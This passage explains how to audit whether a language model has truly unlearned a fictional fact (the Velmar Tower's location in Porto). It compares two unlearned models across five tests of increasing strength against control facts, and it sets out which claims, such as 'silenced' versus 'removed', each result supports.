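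The score for a fact is the logit of its city minus the average logit of the other 19 cities. Before unlearning, "Porto" scores 7.5 for the Velmar Tower. The fact fails a test if it scores higher than all 99 controls. If the weights held no information about the fact, this would happen 1% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm in five tests is at most 5%.

Two unlearning methods produce models A and B. The developer first checks them for general damage, allowing a loss of at most 2 percentage points of accuracy on the 100 facts to keep and on ordinary facts, and a rise of at most 2% in perplexity. Both models pass. The remaining tests run from the cheapest to the most expensive:

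| Test | A: "Porto" | A: highest control | B: "Porto" | B: highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wording used in unlearning | −0.6 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 2.2 |
| 2. New wordings and question formats | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 3. Best result from a route search | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 4. Weights rounded to 4 bits | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 5. Retraining on other forgotten facts | 5.3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

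In test 3, the search gets as many attempts for each control as for the Velmar Tower. For test 5, the developer divides the 200 forgotten facts into five groups of 40 and retrains a copy of the model on the four groups that don't include the Velmar Tower. The developer also runs test 5 on a version of the original model modified so that its later layers hide the facts. If retraining did not bring back "Porto" in that version, passing test 5 would be weak evidence that a fact had been removed.

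Model A fails test 5. Retraining raised "Porto" far above the controls without supplying the answer, so the weights must still have contained it. Model B passes everything. The results allow these claims:

| Result | Wording it allows |
|---|---|
| Fails the damage check | "Unlearning damaged the model, so its failure to name Porto tells us little." |
| Passes test 1 only | "The model no longer names Porto in response to this prompt." |
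| Passes tests 1 and 2 | "The fact is silenced under the wordings and formats we tested." |
| Passes tests 1 to 4, before test 5 | "Neither our route search nor 4-bit rounding recovered the fact." |
| Model A: fails test 5 | "The fact is silenced but not removed." |
| Model B: passes all five | "The fact is unrecovered by all five tests." |

Even for model B, the developer should not write "removed". If the control scores in test 5 range from −2 to 2, "Porto" could keep an advantage of 1 without standing out. Repeating the audit for all 200 facts would make a small average advantage easier to detect, but could still miss facts hidden separately in the model. To claim removal, the developer would need a valid certificate or a model retrained without the 200 facts.

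An audit of the Eiffel Tower's location would give weaker evidence of removal. The developer could not easily find unseen landmarks that are equally famous, and the location can be inferred from too many other facts about Paris. A pass on all five tests would still justify calling the fact unrecovered, but the comparison with controls would reveal much less about what the weights contain.
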